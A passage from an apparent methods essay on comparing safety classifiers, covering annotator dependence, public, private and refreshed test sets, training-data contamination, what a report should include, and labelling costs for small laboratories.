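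Their finding about dependence between raters is more useful. Most annotators label many items, and a strict annotator is strict on all of them. When the simulation kept each batch of comments with its own group of raters, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A tester should therefore spread the discordant items over as many annotators as possible and record who labelled each one.

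A reasonable plan for a comparison under a written policy is to have several people label a small pilot sample, use their disagreements to clarify the policy, and then collect one label per item. Dorner and Hardt recommend a similar plan. A developer who wants to claim that a classifier reflects the range of public opinion needs tens of raters per item and a measure that uses all their answers.

### Public, private and refreshed test sets

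The plan so far uses new items from the traffic the classifiers are meant to handle. Public test sets are cheaper, and some organisations keep their test sets private or regularly replace the items in them.

| | Public | Private | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Items can enter anyone's training data | Copying is unlikely unless the owner sends items to a classifier on someone else's servers | New items are safe until the owner releases them |
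| Cost | Almost nothing for the tester | The owner collects and labels the items and runs every classifier | The owner pays for new items and labels each time, and reruns older classifiers |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can repeat the test | Outsiders have to trust the owner | Anyone can repeat a released edition, but scores from different editions aren't comparable |

The *Baszta* developers found that their training corpus contained 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a public Polish safety benchmark, and 765 of the 900 items in an adversarial version of it. They excluded both from their results. They removed the overlapping items from two other sets and found no overlap with another two.

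Keeping a test set private protects mainly against that kind of copying. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and argues that a private set prevents only the direct type. For example, if the owner of a private set hires the same annotators who labelled a developer's training data, that developer's classifier keeps its advantage even though nobody has leaked an item.

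Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, even if it is private, because developers keep the changes that happen to score well on it. To limit this, Blum and Hardt proposed the "ladder" in 2015, which reveals a new score only if it is substantially better than the previous best. Musgrove and colleagues note that in many regulated settings, developers of medical software can't reuse a validation set after updating a model. LiveBench, a general test for language models that Young cites, replaces questions every month.

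For a single claim about a small gain, the best compromise is probably to draw a new set, use it once, and then publish it. Nobody can have trained on the items before the comparison, and anyone can check the result afterwards. The main drawback is that labels on the items where two classifiers disagree are of limited use for testing a third, which will disagree with the first two on other items. A developer who expects to compare more classifiers should run them all first and then label every item on which any two differ. If real messages are too private or too dangerous to release, the developer can publish the verdicts and labels under item numbers and let an outside auditor read the text.

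### What to report

A report on a small gain should include:

- the safety policy, the smallest gain worth acting on and the sample-size calculation, all with a date before the test
- where the items came from, when, and which ones share a source
- each classifier's version, prompt template and threshold, and the data used to set the threshold
- the search for overlap with each classifier's training data, or a statement that nobody could search it
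- how many annotators labelled each item, what they could see, and how often they agreed on discordant items
- the number of discordant items that each classifier got right, separately for harmful and harmless items, with an interval for the gain
- a file with one row per item, containing both verdicts, both confidence scores, every individual label and an anonymous code for each annotator

*Benchmark Contamination* proposes a standard disclosure form with four fields, including one for contamination controls, and accepts "unknown" as an answer. Allowing that answer makes sense for the whole list, because a developer who had to leave out uncertain items would have a reason to guess.

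### Whether small laboratories can afford it

The basic example takes fairly little work, so this approach isn't limited to large companies. If a label takes one minute, 500 labels take a little over eight hours, while three labels on each of the 6,300 items, the way most public sets are made, would take 315 hours. Running the classifiers is also quick. Even GuardReasoner-8B, at 792 milliseconds per item, would process 6,300 items in under an hour and a half (own calculations).

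Choosing a model takes fewer labels than measuring how much better it is than the others. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes a method that picks the most informative items to label. On a paraphrase test and an image test, the method found a model close to the best with 57% to 75% fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

The objection is stronger when the gain is smaller or the items are harder. Detecting a half-point gain with labels that are 80% accurate would take about 70,000 items and 5,600 labels, or 93 hours of work (own calculation). Many small laboratories also have no traffic to sample from, and they may not be able to find or pay qualified annotators for subjects such as weapons or child abuse. They can still limit their claims to what they have measured, for instance by reporting that a classifier is faster and within two points of a rival's accuracy.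 They can also run both classifiers on whatever items they have and publish the verdicts, so a group with more money can label the items on which they disagree.
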